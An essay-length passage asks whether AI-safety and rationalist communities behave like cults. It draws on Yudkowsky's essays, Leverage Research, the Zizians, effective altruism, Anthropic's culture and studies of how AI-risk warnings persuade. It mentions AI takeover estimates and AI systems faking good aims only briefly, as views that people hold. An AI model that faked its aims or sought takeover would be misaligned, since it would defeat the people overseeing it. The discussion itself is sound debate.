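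The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on the paper, says that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the original research. Some of his evidence can be read another way. He counts Martin's remark to the magazine that she never expected a physical rescue as a recantation, but it could equally be a way of excusing the prophecy. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a reinterpretation than a confession of error. Kelly has a stronger case that the group dissolved, that its recruiting didn't begin with the failure, and that the observers interfered. Those findings are enough to rule out using the book to predict what a disappointed group will do.

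Martin and the Laugheads stopped predicting the flood but went on believing in extraterrestrials and psychic messages, and in May 1955 the Laugheads waited for another saucer that a different psychic had promised. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because the failed prophecy was Martin's and belief in UFOs was common in their circle before they met her. But Yudkowsky also gave up a date, in his prediction for 2021, and kept his wider belief. The Laugheads had only more messages to support theirs. Whether the comparison is fair to Yudkowsky depends on what supports his, and since 2025 that has included tests and incidents that people who disagree with him can examine.

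## Whether the communities around AI risk behave like cults

Dorothy Martin's followers were free to stop believing her, but in some groups a member who questions the leader may lose a job, a home and every close friend at once. Members of such groups may not change what they say aloud even after a prediction plainly fails. Their statements are therefore poor evidence about any danger, including a real one.

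### What makes a group high-control

*How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, written anonymously by an effective altruist, reports finding no established academic definition of "cult" and no checklist. Many sociologists of religion avoid the word. The term "high-control group" is narrower because it depends on what a group does to its members, not on how strange their beliefs are. For each of the four main features of a high-control group, there is a similar but harmless feature that is easy to mistake for it.

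| Feature | Harmless relative | High-control form |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Members mostly make friends with one another | The group cuts members off from family and outside friends |
| Punished dissent | Colleagues argue back, sometimes rudely | Doubters lose their home, their friends or their safety |
| One unquestioned authority | A founder's opinions carry extra weight | Nobody can overrule the leader or appeal to anyone else |
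| Control of private life | The work takes up evenings and weekends | The leader decides how members sleep, spend money and choose partners |

The psychologist Margaret Singer, whose warning signs appear in *Common Properties of Potentially Destructive and Dangerous Cults* (Brailey, 2007), stressed that cult members have nowhere outside the group to appeal. A schoolteacher who feels unjustly treated can take the complaint beyond the school, while a cult member can appeal only to the leader.

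A movement such as environmentalism has a shared goal, but no one person can expel anybody from it. A subculture has its own slang and parties, and people drift in and out. A company with a strong mission is harder to tell apart from a high-control group because its boss can sack people, but the boss's power normally ends with the working day, and employment law limits it. Despite its legal form, a small company may have most of the features in the table if its staff all live together and take psychological guidance from their managers.

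### How a good cause becomes cultish

Yudkowsky wrote about the problem in December 2007, when few people outside his circle had heard of AI risk. In *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, he argued that human nature makes groups cultish by default, even when their cause has no hidden flaw, and that they have to keep working to prevent it. A second essay, *Cultish Countercultishness*, names several of the mechanisms.

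An imaginary club that meets every week to discuss AI risk shows how a group can become cultish. Its members admire a certain book about AI risk. Because of the halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality colour our view of the rest, they begin to trust the author on diet and economics too. Each merit they find makes the next one easier to believe, and Yudkowsky calls the runaway version a "happy death spiral". Meanwhile, the members start to sort people into those who understand and those who don't. Because they all leaned the same way from the start, talking to one another pushes them towards more extreme views, which psychologists call group polarisation. Eventually it feels disloyal to point out a bad argument for the right conclusion, which Yudkowsky calls "uncriticality".

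Evaporative cooling, another of his mechanisms, occurs when the less worried members leave a group. Suppose five of the club's ten members put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other five put it at 90%, so the average is 50%. If three of the members at 10% get tired of the atmosphere and leave, the average rises to 67%, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who stay also hear fewer objections. Yudkowsky illustrated this elsewhere with *When Prophecy Fails*, but Kelly's work on the archives has since made that a poor example.

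His account draws on general psychology and includes no count of how many causes have become cultish. Most campaigning charities never come close to abuses such as starving a disobedient volunteer. Yudkowsky could answer that they resist the tendency, but unless someone can measure the resistance separately from the result, that answer fits any result. It is also convenient for the founder of a community to say that every community has this problem. To his credit, he included his own, writing that both of his favourite causes, rationality and powerful AI, were at risk, and that people might turn the idea of a powerful AI into a "Super Happy Agent" about which they would believe anything nice.

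### The fear of looking like a cult

*Cultish Countercultishness* is mostly about people who ask nervously, "This isn't a cult, is it?" Yudkowsky thinks the question makes them reason worse. Because it calls for a yes or a no, critics and defenders each search a checklist for one item that supports their answer, then stop looking. People who are relieved to decide that their group isn't a cult also have no reason to keep watching it. He would rather ask how much cultishness a group has and where, much as an engineer measures the energy an engine wastes.

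He also suspects that the nervousness depends on how weird a belief is and has little to do with harm. People ask whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, is a cult, but they don't ask this about a party rally, where the crowd divides the world into friends and enemies just as readily. He traces this to the fear of dissenting alone. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, actors all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and many of the real subjects went along with them. He argues that the same fear keeps outsiders away from a flying-saucer cult and stops its members from leaving.

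*How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* provides a small example of the distortion. Its author stayed anonymous to avoid becoming the first name people associated with the phrase "EA as a cult". If a sympathetic member hesitates to sign a post on preventing abuse, the stigma of the cult label is already keeping useful information from the group.

A bad leader could use the same argument, since it gives members a reason to dismiss outsiders' alarm as discomfort with new ideas. Yudkowsky noticed this and complained that any reply he made sounded like something an evil guru would say. But he sees no legitimate reason to deprive people of sleep or threaten dissenters with beatings. Either practice is reason enough not to join a group, whether or not anyone calls it a cult.

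### Leverage Research and the Zizians

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research in 2011 to study psychology, in the hope of producing people who could solve the world's largest problems. It helped organise early effective altruist conferences, though AI was never its main subject. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, who had spent more than two years in its network, published an account of her experience. She described colleagues who were also housemates and friends, and who spent hours examining each other's thoughts. The people who led these sessions could also affect a member's standing at work. Members believed their group might be one of very few capable of saving the world. Towards the end, some feared that they were passing harmful mental "objects", or demons, to one another. The project broke up in 2019, and Curzi had symptoms of trauma afterwards.

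Anders responded with a public letter of sympathy, and other former members remembered the place more fondly. If Curzi's account is accurate, Leverage came close to controlling its members' private lives and isolated them somewhat, because it supplied their work, homes and friends. But it did not lock them in, and its founder dissolved it.

The Zizians are a far more serious case. Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. LaSota came to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s out of concern about AI, took part in rationalist programmes and then fell out with the organisations that ran them. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a masked protest outside a rationalist retreat. By early 2025 the authorities had linked the group to six violent deaths, including those of a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania and a US Border Patrol agent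 in Vermont. Two of the six were associates of the group. Prosecutors have charged several people, and at least one of those arrested has publicly denied murder.

Former acquaintances say that people around LaSota cut themselves off from old friends and experimented with sleep, on the theory that the two halves of the brain are separate persons who can rest in turn. Both would be signs of a high-control group, although how far LaSota directed anyone is disputed. The members combined fear of AI with radical veganism and a refusal to ever give in to threats. None of the killings was an attack on an AI company, so the group is connected to AI risk more by how its members met than by what they are accused of doing.

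### Why such groups formed near the rationalists

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in Asterisk, Brennan interviewed people who had known the small groups with very strange beliefs in the community's history, of which she counts perhaps half a dozen. Several blamed the Sequences, the long series of early essays by Yudkowsky that brought most rationalists together, for supplying the ideas these groups built on. The essays imply that there is an art of thinking better, that a reader can master it, and that those who do may decide humanity's future. Brennan says flatly that this isn't true, but it attracts people who want an authority to remake their minds and give them a part in saving humanity. The ordinary community disappoints them, and they may find what they want in a small group with a confident leader.

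Brennan doesn't blame Yudkowsky's conduct. Yudkowsky has kept out of community-building since the first rationalist group house, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation. This counts against the idea that the rationalists as a whole have one unquestioned authority. His essays could still be to blame, since a text can attract followers its author never wanted.

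Brennan also noticed that the groups that went wrong tended to spend their days on one another's psychology, where no outside evidence could show that they were mistaken. A software team, by contrast, learns of a mistake when its program crashes. If this explanation is right, the danger comes from combining enormous stakes, a promise of self-transformation and the lack of an outside check, and only the enormous stakes apply to a researcher who runs experiments on AI agents.

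The explanation is plausible but nearly untested. It rests on about six groups, which Brennan chose because they were strange. Nobody has counted such groups among comparable young, clever, uprooted people in yoga schools, start-ups, churches and radical politics, so we don't know whether rationalists produce more of them than other people do. Rationalists also write about their failures at length online, which makes those failures easier to find.

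The share of people involved also depends on who counts as a member of the community. If 200 people passed through the six groups, they would make up 2% of a community of 10,000 people who know one another, or 0.2% of a community of 100,000 people who have read the essays. The Zizians had broken with most of the smaller community, and rationalists had warned each other about them, so a critic who includes them because they once read LessWrong should calculate the share using the larger community.

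### The wider rationalist and effective altruist communities

*Is EA a cult?*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, says that the movement has some features people associate with cults, such as the money and energy its members spend on winning converts. The post denies that EA is a cult "in the extreme sense of the word" but says that outsiders who get that impression aren't crazy.

Torres, who was once part of these communities, calls EA a cult and points to its reverence for a few founders, its preoccupation with IQ and its members' fear of criticising the people who fund them. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp published a critical paper on how the field studies existential risk. They wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and sleep in the dispute over whether to publish it, and that colleagues had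 worried about losing funding. In 2023 Cremer described a draft scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism for scoring people on qualities that included IQ and being "value-aligned".

This is good evidence of pressure on dissenters. When a few donors supply most of a small field's money, critics risk their careers even if nobody threatens them. But losing a grant is less serious than losing a home, and university departments punish awkward colleagues in similar ways. Cremer and Kemp published their account under their own names on the EA forum, where readers voted it up. Members who pledge a tenth of their income give it to charities, not to a leader, and most live and work among people who have never heard of the movement. So the evidence Torres cites fits a movement with concentrated funding better than a high-control group. Torres is also in a bitter quarrel with effective altruists,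 which is a reason to rely more on the documents than on the label.

In Berkeley and a few other hubs, a person's employer, landlord, friends and partner may all belong to the movement. In 2023 several women told Time magazine about sexual misconduct in effective altruist circles where working and private lives overlapped in this way. Such overlap can make it risky to complain, even if nobody planned it.

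Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the same people produce knowledge in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. A newcomer might find the subject on a forum, get career advice from an organisation in the movement, and win a prize that other members judge. Along the way, moral conviction and factual claims become hard to separate.

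Ahmed and her colleagues describe this without the word "cult", which makes their description more useful. Nuclear physicists also train, fund and review one another, but they have to convince people who don't share their moral outlook, and experiments often prove them wrong. The study is qualitative and doesn't measure how much more closed AI safety is than other young fields, but it gives outsiders a reason not to treat agreement among AI safety researchers as many independent opinions.

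### Anthropic

In November 2026 Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported on Anthropic's culture, after more than ten current and former employees spoke to the paper. The Vietnamese news site Znews recounts her story in detail in *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD* ("Inside the culture of a trillion-dollar AI company"). Employees call themselves "Ants". Twice a month Amodei talks to the whole company about AI, geopolitics and the future of society, in meetings that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Even candidates for administrative and policy jobs face a culture interview, and one said the company had asked them to read Amodei's essays beforehand.

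According to an unnamed source, a recruiter told a rejected candidate that the interview had been a kind of test of whether they were ready to join the cult. The remark could be an admission, but it sounds at least as much like a joke, and groups that really control their members seldom advertise it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported that the interview included a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Its source, an applicant, asked for anonymity because they feared hurting their job prospects.

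The most serious allegation comes from a former employee, who said that Anthropic investigated who had leaked Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East, and that the person it identified then lost their job. Anthropic declined to comment on the investigation. If the account is true, Anthropic punished someone for a leak, as many companies do. It would be evidence that Anthropic punishes dissent only if the person lost their job for disagreeing with Amodei.

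The people who spoke under their own names made milder claims. Arpit Gupta, an economist at New York University, attended a two-day event that Anthropic held for outsiders and got the impression that the company disliked the public conversation about AI and wanted to change it. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work with Amodei, recalled that in 2016 Amodei wrote essays on a computer and printer with no internet connection because he feared his research ideas would reach the wrong people. Irving also thinks Anthropic is becoming more like its competitors as it gets drawn into the race, which is nearly the opposite of calling it a cult.

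Much of the stronger language comes from commentators. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* calls Amodei the company's "high priest", though the engineer it names, Boris Cherny, says only that people work there to make AI safe. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, says that some researchers find the staff "cultish" and sees religious overtones in the Vision Quests. D'Ancona (2026) uses the word in the headline *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, and the article complains about "pious claims" and a trillion-dollar flotation. Znews says that Anthropic chooses staff for their absolute agreement with its chief executive, which goes further than its evidence.

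None of these accounts describes a company that separates people from their families or runs their private lives. Cults often take their members' savings, whereas the flotation made nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees millionaires, according to The Week. Amodei's authority is the closest resemblance to a cult. Some outsiders who dealt with the company noticed that its staff kept repeating his positions. Amodei describes the meetings as a place for candour, and told a podcast that he can be "entirely unfiltered" with people he trusts (Fortune, 2026). Staff may argue with him there, and Znews reports that he encourages discussion. It would be more informative to know whether anyone has changed his mind on something important, but the reports don't include a case.

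A company can have little dissent without punishing any if it hires people who already accept its mission. In what Yudkowsky calls evaporative cooling, doubters leave a group after joining it, but a culture interview can screen them out before they are hired. The agreement of 5,300 people selected partly for agreeing is weak evidence that they are right. The selection is also imperfect, since Axios reports that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

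One former employee described to the Post how the mission can distort judgement. People at Anthropic see themselves as the responsible ones, the employee said, and therefore consider it responsible to gain more power. This is the halo effect applied to a company's own ambitions, and the new fortunes strengthen it, because an employee with millions in shares has a financial reason to think that the company does good by growing.

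People do leave Anthropic and speak openly about their concerns. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 because he feared that the AI race could threaten humanity. Ivan Vendrov, another former employee, wrote under his own name about the "fear-greed complex" that had paralysed him there. His essay is nonetheless called *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), and he describes the same mood across the Bay Area.

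### Open disagreement, and people who came from outside

The people most afraid of AI often criticise one another. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read rationalist blogger who fears that AI could end humanity, calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up AI research, and several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz replied in *AI #194* that people had updated their views too much, and he told readers to be ready for 2029 to arrive with things "mostly normal".

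Arguments about dates are weak evidence that a community isn't a cult, because members of an apocalyptic sect can also argue about dates. A harder test is whether someone can reject the danger itself and still be welcome. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, has never accepted his picture of a sudden takeover, and remains a popular guest at rationalist events. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One prizewinner argued that the chance of an AI learning to fake good aims by default was below 1%. High-control groups don't usually pay people to argue against their central fear. Still, insiders judged the contest, and a prominent economist risks less by dissenting than a junior employee who lives in a group house.

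Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are better evidence that the fear doesn't depend on membership. Both helped to invent deep learning, and neither came from LessWrong or effective altruism. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. He had thought machines were decades away from matching people, but he changed his mind when he saw what language models could do and considered how easily digital copies share what they learn. According to Common Dreams, he has recently warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Bengio told the BBC in 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Someone who has spent forty years on a technology has strong reasons to think well of it, so both men changed their minds against their own interests.

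Hinton and Bengio weren't entirely independent of the rationalists, however. By 2023 the argument for AI risk had circulated for years, and Bengio knew of it well before it worried him. Rationalists may have supplied the reasoning even where they didn't supply the friends, the housing or the job. But Hinton and Bengio accepted that reasoning without belonging to a closed group, so pressure from such a group can't be the only reason people accept it. Other experts outside the group reject it, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with both of them and thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated.

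## Effects on credibility with researchers, the public and governments

Even a correct warning can fail if the people who could act on it have stopped listening. Some people who worry about AI think this has already happened and blame the religious-sounding language of others on their own side. Others think the language had little to do with it.

### Amodei's account of the backlash

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case against such language in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay that he published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. Near the beginning Amodei tells readers to "avoid doomerism". He means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, any habit of thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious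 way". His argument has five steps:

1. When worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalistic social media accounts.
2. They used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.
3. This made a backlash inevitable, and the issue became culturally polarised and then gridlocked.
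4. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions and the risks were not, although the real danger was closer than before.
5. People should therefore discuss the risks soberly and factually, so that their case survives changes in political fashion.

The rule would restrain only people who are more worried than he is, but he extends it to optimists in a footnote. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay about the benefits of AI, warned against treating those benefits as a prophecy of salvation. He now adds that prophecies of salvation and of doom are both unhelpful, for basically the same reasons.

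Readers can also apply the rule to Amodei. He opens with a scene from the science fiction film *Contact*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage", and ends by saying that survival depends partly on "our spirit and our soul". He could fairly answer that he also defines the kind of system he means, says roughly when it might arrive and lists ways he could be wrong. But if that precision is what makes his warning respectable, other precise warnings that use some religious language are respectable too.

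His second step also conflates complaints about religious language with complaints about extreme demands. One person might say that a machine god is about to judge humanity, while another asks governments, in dry legal language, to close every large data centre. The request to close data centres doesn't sound religious, but it threatens far more money. If extreme demands caused the backlash, changing the vocabulary would not have prevented it.

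Amodei doesn't name or quote the people he has in mind, so his historical account is hard to check. Nobody can count how often those people used religious language, or compare when they used it with when political support fell.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz liked much of the essay, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he disputes this argument at almost every step. He first objects to the label "quasi-religious", which he thinks Amodei uses to lower the status of people who are more worried than Amodei is, and to distance himself from critics who say the same about him. Mowshowitz calls this an attack by association, because it makes readers think less of an argument without addressing it.

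He recommends a longer objection by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agrees with the essay's core message but puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. Greenblatt accepts that some people who expect disaster are sensationalist, but objects to confusing their existence with "the very idea that risk is very high". Amodei similarly wouldn't want to answer for everyone who thinks the risk is low.

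Greenblatt's distinction matters because of how Amodei defines his terms. A reader who is told that doomerism is quasi-religious, and then meets a researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%, may assume the researcher is a doomer without asking how they arrived at the figure. Amodei says that many people have thought about AI risk in an "analytic and sober way" for years, but he doesn't say whether someone can do so and conclude that catastrophe is likely.

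Mowshowitz defends the language by arguing that any accurate description of a world with very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He thinks people who compare a plain argument about physical consequences to religion are matching surface patterns. This defence works well for someone who says that AI could kill everyone, but poorly for someone who says that AI is our punishment for pride, because the subject doesn't require that wording.

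He concedes more about the demands. He thinks the pause letter, a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, was a mistake, and says he thought so at the time. He also thought several proposed laws applied above too low a threshold of computing power. Still, he thinks every important cause has people who overreach, and that most of those warning about AI have been "extraordinarily restrained".

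Mowshowitz mainly blames the backlash on a coordinated effort by powerful people with money at stake. He points out that they use religious language freely themselves, citing Andreessen's description of AI as the "Philosopher's Stone", which alchemists hoped would turn lead into gold. If religious language were enough to ruin a political cause, it should have hurt the accelerationists too, but by Amodei's own account policymakers have moved in their direction. Promises of wealth may put people off less than warnings of death do, but in that case the problem is the bad news rather than the religious tone.

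Amodei's essay supports the commercial explanation more than its opening suggests. Near the end, he says that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that so much money makes even the simplest safety measures hard to adopt. He also says that Anthropic has argued cautiously throughout, and that US policymakers have largely rejected even its proposals for export controls on chips and "judicious regulation". So the sober approach he recommends has mostly failed too. The history of tobacco weakens the possible reply that alarmists had already turned the audience against everyone. Doctors warned about smoking in the dry language of medical statistics, and the tobacco industry still fought them for decades.

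The commercial explanation is also incomplete. Companies with money at stake look for attacks that will work on their audience, and "cult" might work better against people who sound like one. If so, religious language would partly explain the form of the backlash, even if money explained why there was one. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz offers a measurement that would separate these influences.

### The cost of restraint

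Mowshowitz's last objection is to the remedy of restraint, because "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying." He complains that Amodei uses the heading "autonomy risks" for what others would call an AI takeover, which he says gives readers who would rather not hear the warning an easy way to avoid it.

He overstates this a little, since the text under that heading refers several times to AI exterminating humanity. But many people see only headings and summaries. One summary of the essay that Mowshowitz links to has three million views and presents Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

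Restrained wording can also make a claim less technical by making it less precise. Amodei once said on stage that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A listener could take this to mean mass unemployment, a war or the end of the human species, and each would require a different policy. "A 25% chance that AI kills most people" would be more alarming but easier to argue with, because it specifies an outcome.

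How blunt a warning is about the stakes is separate from whether it uses religious language. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is blunt about the stakes and doesn't mention prophecy or salvation, so people can follow Amodei's advice about religious language and Mowshowitz's advice about bluntness at the same time.

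### How false alarms reduce trust

People who warn about AI risk can also lose an audience by being wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists this "cry wolf" effect among the things that could make the danger hard to discuss. If too many concerns raised in the name of existential safety later turn out to be unreasonable, others may come to see the whole subject as inflammatory.

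Suppose an official thinks a group of forecasters is equally likely to be careful or careless. If disasters follow 80% of a careful group's alarms and 10% of a careless group's, then for the official, the group's first alarm has a 45% chance of being right.

| False alarms so far | Chance that the group is careful | Chance that its next alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| One | 18% | 23% |
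| Two | 5% | 13% |

The official in this example is right to trust the group less after two failures, but the next alarm may still be true. The official should not ignore it, because a 13% chance that a dam will burst is a good reason to send someone to look.

Whether a prediction is a false alarm does not depend on its tone. If a committee predicts in dull prose that a disaster will happen by 2025, and none does, it has raised a false alarm. A preacher who says that AI will destroy us one day has not raised one, because the claim has no deadline. Religious language would contribute to the cry-wolf effect only if it made people careless about dates and evidence, or made their failed predictions more memorable.

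Audiences may also mistake a warning for a false alarm. Mowshowitz says that people took not having died yet as proof that the danger was overblown, and that the same happened with nuclear war. Three years without a catastrophe don't refute an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and a forecaster can make that clear by publishing the probability and the deadline together.

Amodei's argument depends on policymakers distrusting careful researchers because of what sensational accounts wrote. If the two groups are unrelated, this distrust is a mistake, and the researchers can reduce it by showing that their own record is separate. This is harder for the many researchers who share funders, forums and a social circle with the people who raised the false alarms, because an outsider can reasonably treat the two records as related.

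*ARCHES* also describes the opposite danger. It cites research suggesting that climate scientists may have understated their estimates because they didn't want to seem alarmist. Suppose ten AI researchers each believe that the risk is 10%, but each says 3% in public to appear sensible. A legislator who consults all ten will wrongly conclude that they believe the risk is 3%.

The same list includes association with science fiction, which could lead people to take the danger less seriously than they should, and politicisation, in which views on AI risk become tied to party loyalty, as views on climate change did in the United States. The worry Amodei describes as a lesson of 2023 and 2024 was therefore already in print in 2020.

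### Researchers

The most direct evidence concerns machine learning researchers. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Vael Gates and Collin Burns, 2022) reports a pilot study of 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. Gates and Burns showed them introductory texts about AI safety and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. The participants preferred texts written by and for machine learning researchers, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical.

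The unpopular texts weren't religious or sensational, so this result supports Amodei less than it first seems to. Readers of Gates and Burns noticed that the writing of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, had scored badly, and that Carlsmith had made similar arguments in a similar philosophical style. Both write carefully, with numbered premises and explicit probabilities, and should have done well if sobriety were enough to win over engineers.

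*More Is Different*, a series by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, scored high. Steinhardt argues that systems can develop new kinds of behaviour as they grow, and that engineers should take philosophical thought experiments more seriously than they do. His readers may have accepted this because he is an engineer. The pilot can't separate the effects of author, style and argument, because they varied together.

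A popular text may also leave out the alarming part. One reader suggested that Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct about existential risk, and that gentler introductions might persuade more researchers but steer them towards less relevant work. Another wondered whether busy people had really spent over an hour on Carlsmith's report. According to the replies to Gates and Burns, most texts had 28 readers and a few had 29 or 30, far too few to settle a disagreement about style. The study also dates from 2022, before most of the language Amodei complains about appeared.

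A larger survey gives a better idea of what researchers object to. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people who had published or worked in machine learning, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

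| Statement | Share of all who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
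| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think people overstate the risks, as the first two rows show, at least 20% must think both. These people take the subject seriously but find the way it is usually presented exaggerated. They are the readers most likely to be won over by a calmer presentation, so Amodei's advice makes sense for them. But they may have meant that the estimates were too high, which a change of tone wouldn't fix.

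Field drew his nine statements from interviews in 2022, in which Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to about a hundred AI researchers. He had a language model extract the main objections and replies from 42 of the transcripts, then reworded the nine most important as statements. They are about how far away AGI is, whether AI will have goals of its own, whether people could switch it off, and so on. None is about religion, cults or tone. This agrees with what Truong and colleagues found in the podcast interviews, where the comparison with religion almost never appeared as an argument. An AI researcher might hesitate to tell an interviewer that her field resembles a cult, so the interviews probably understate how many think so.

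Those interviews also suggest that researchers will listen to the argument when someone presents it to them directly. Five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and people tend to be polite about an interviewer's influence on them. Even so, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers had dismissed the whole subject as religion.

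Many participants in Field's survey didn't know basic concepts of AI risk. Field reports in his summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the fourth step of the risk argument. The result in his table is less extreme, with 63% having either never heard of it or heard only the name. By either figure, most of these experts had accepted or rejected the danger without knowing one of the main arguments for it. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts.

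Field concludes that communication should begin by explaining the concepts. That is sensible, but the correlation doesn't show that knowledge causes concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and two or three different answers could shift their averages a good deal. With a response rate of 10%, the survey may also have missed researchers who dismiss the subject and delete emails about it.

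Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, and asked about the nine statements before and after they read it. The texts were a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee; and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI. Random assignment is the right way to measure a message's effect, but these texts differ in author, argument, length and age as well as in vividness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of religious or dramatic language. Each text also had fewer than 30 readers.

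To isolate the effect of religious imagery on credibility, an experimenter would need to write four versions of the same warning, with the same facts and the same author's name. Two would be blunt about extinction and two guarded, and one version in each pair would use religious imagery. If 50% of readers found the plain version credible and 45% found the religious one credible, the experimenter would need about 1,600 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment with 28 readers per version would be unlikely to detect it.

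### The public

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011) gave 97 Berkeley students a news article about global warming. Every version began with the same scientific facts, but half the students read an ending about apocalyptic consequences and the other half read one about possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical that global warming was real, especially if they had earlier agreed that the world is basically just.

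In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer had 45 volunteers from across the United States unscramble sentences. For half of them, the sentences were about justice prevailing. Everyone then watched a video showing innocent children in danger from climate change. The volunteers who had unscrambled the sentences about justice became more sceptical about climate change and less willing to change how they lived. Feinberg and Willer explain both results by arguing that a disaster that strikes innocent people contradicts the belief that the world is fair, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the disaster.

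If this applies to AI, a forecast of accidental extinction should meet more resistance than a religious apocalypse, which preserves justice because the wicked suffer and the good survive. So the psychology that supposedly explains why doom-laden warnings fail gives no reason to think they fail because they resemble religion.

The experiments were small, though, and a much larger one produced more complicated results. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used frightening information to provoke negative emotions. It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But other interventions worked best for strengthening belief and for raising support for climate policy, and those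 effects were only 2 or 3%. None of the eleven increased the effort people put into a task that would get real trees planted, and several reduced it.

These results partly support both Amodei and Mowshowitz. Frightening messages spread, so sensational accounts could come to dominate social media, and a guarded message might never reach anyone. But spreading a message doesn't necessarily make people believe it or act on it. The results are also about climate change, on which many participants had formed an opinion years earlier. They may not carry over to AI, which most people know partly from films and partly from using it at work.

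Amodei notes that the public, unlike policymakers, "does seem to be very concerned" about AI. He thinks some of this concern is right, such as worry about jobs, and some is misguided, such as worry about the water that data centres use. If the public is as concerned as he says, religious-sounding warnings haven't made it complacent. They may have had no effect, since people can worry about losing their jobs to AI without hearing such warnings.

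The religious label can still affect how readers judge a particular speaker. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport discusses an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who think AI progress is stalling. Yudkowsky replied that he had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn. Newport, a computer scientist and one of those critics, took this to mean that only "the original true believers" could take part in the discussion, and said it was more about righteousness than truth.

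Newport's complaint is fair, because Yudkowsky had answered a question about evidence with a remark about seniority. But it would have been enough to say that he didn't answer the question. The phrase "true believers" adds a theory about why he didn't, which one flippant reply does little to support. It also encourages readers to discount everything else Yudkowsky says, including the claims he gives reasons for. Newport's advice not to mistake conviction for correctness applies to critics too, including Newport himself, whose view that progress was stalling has held up poorly given the faster progress METR measured in late 2026.

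### Governments

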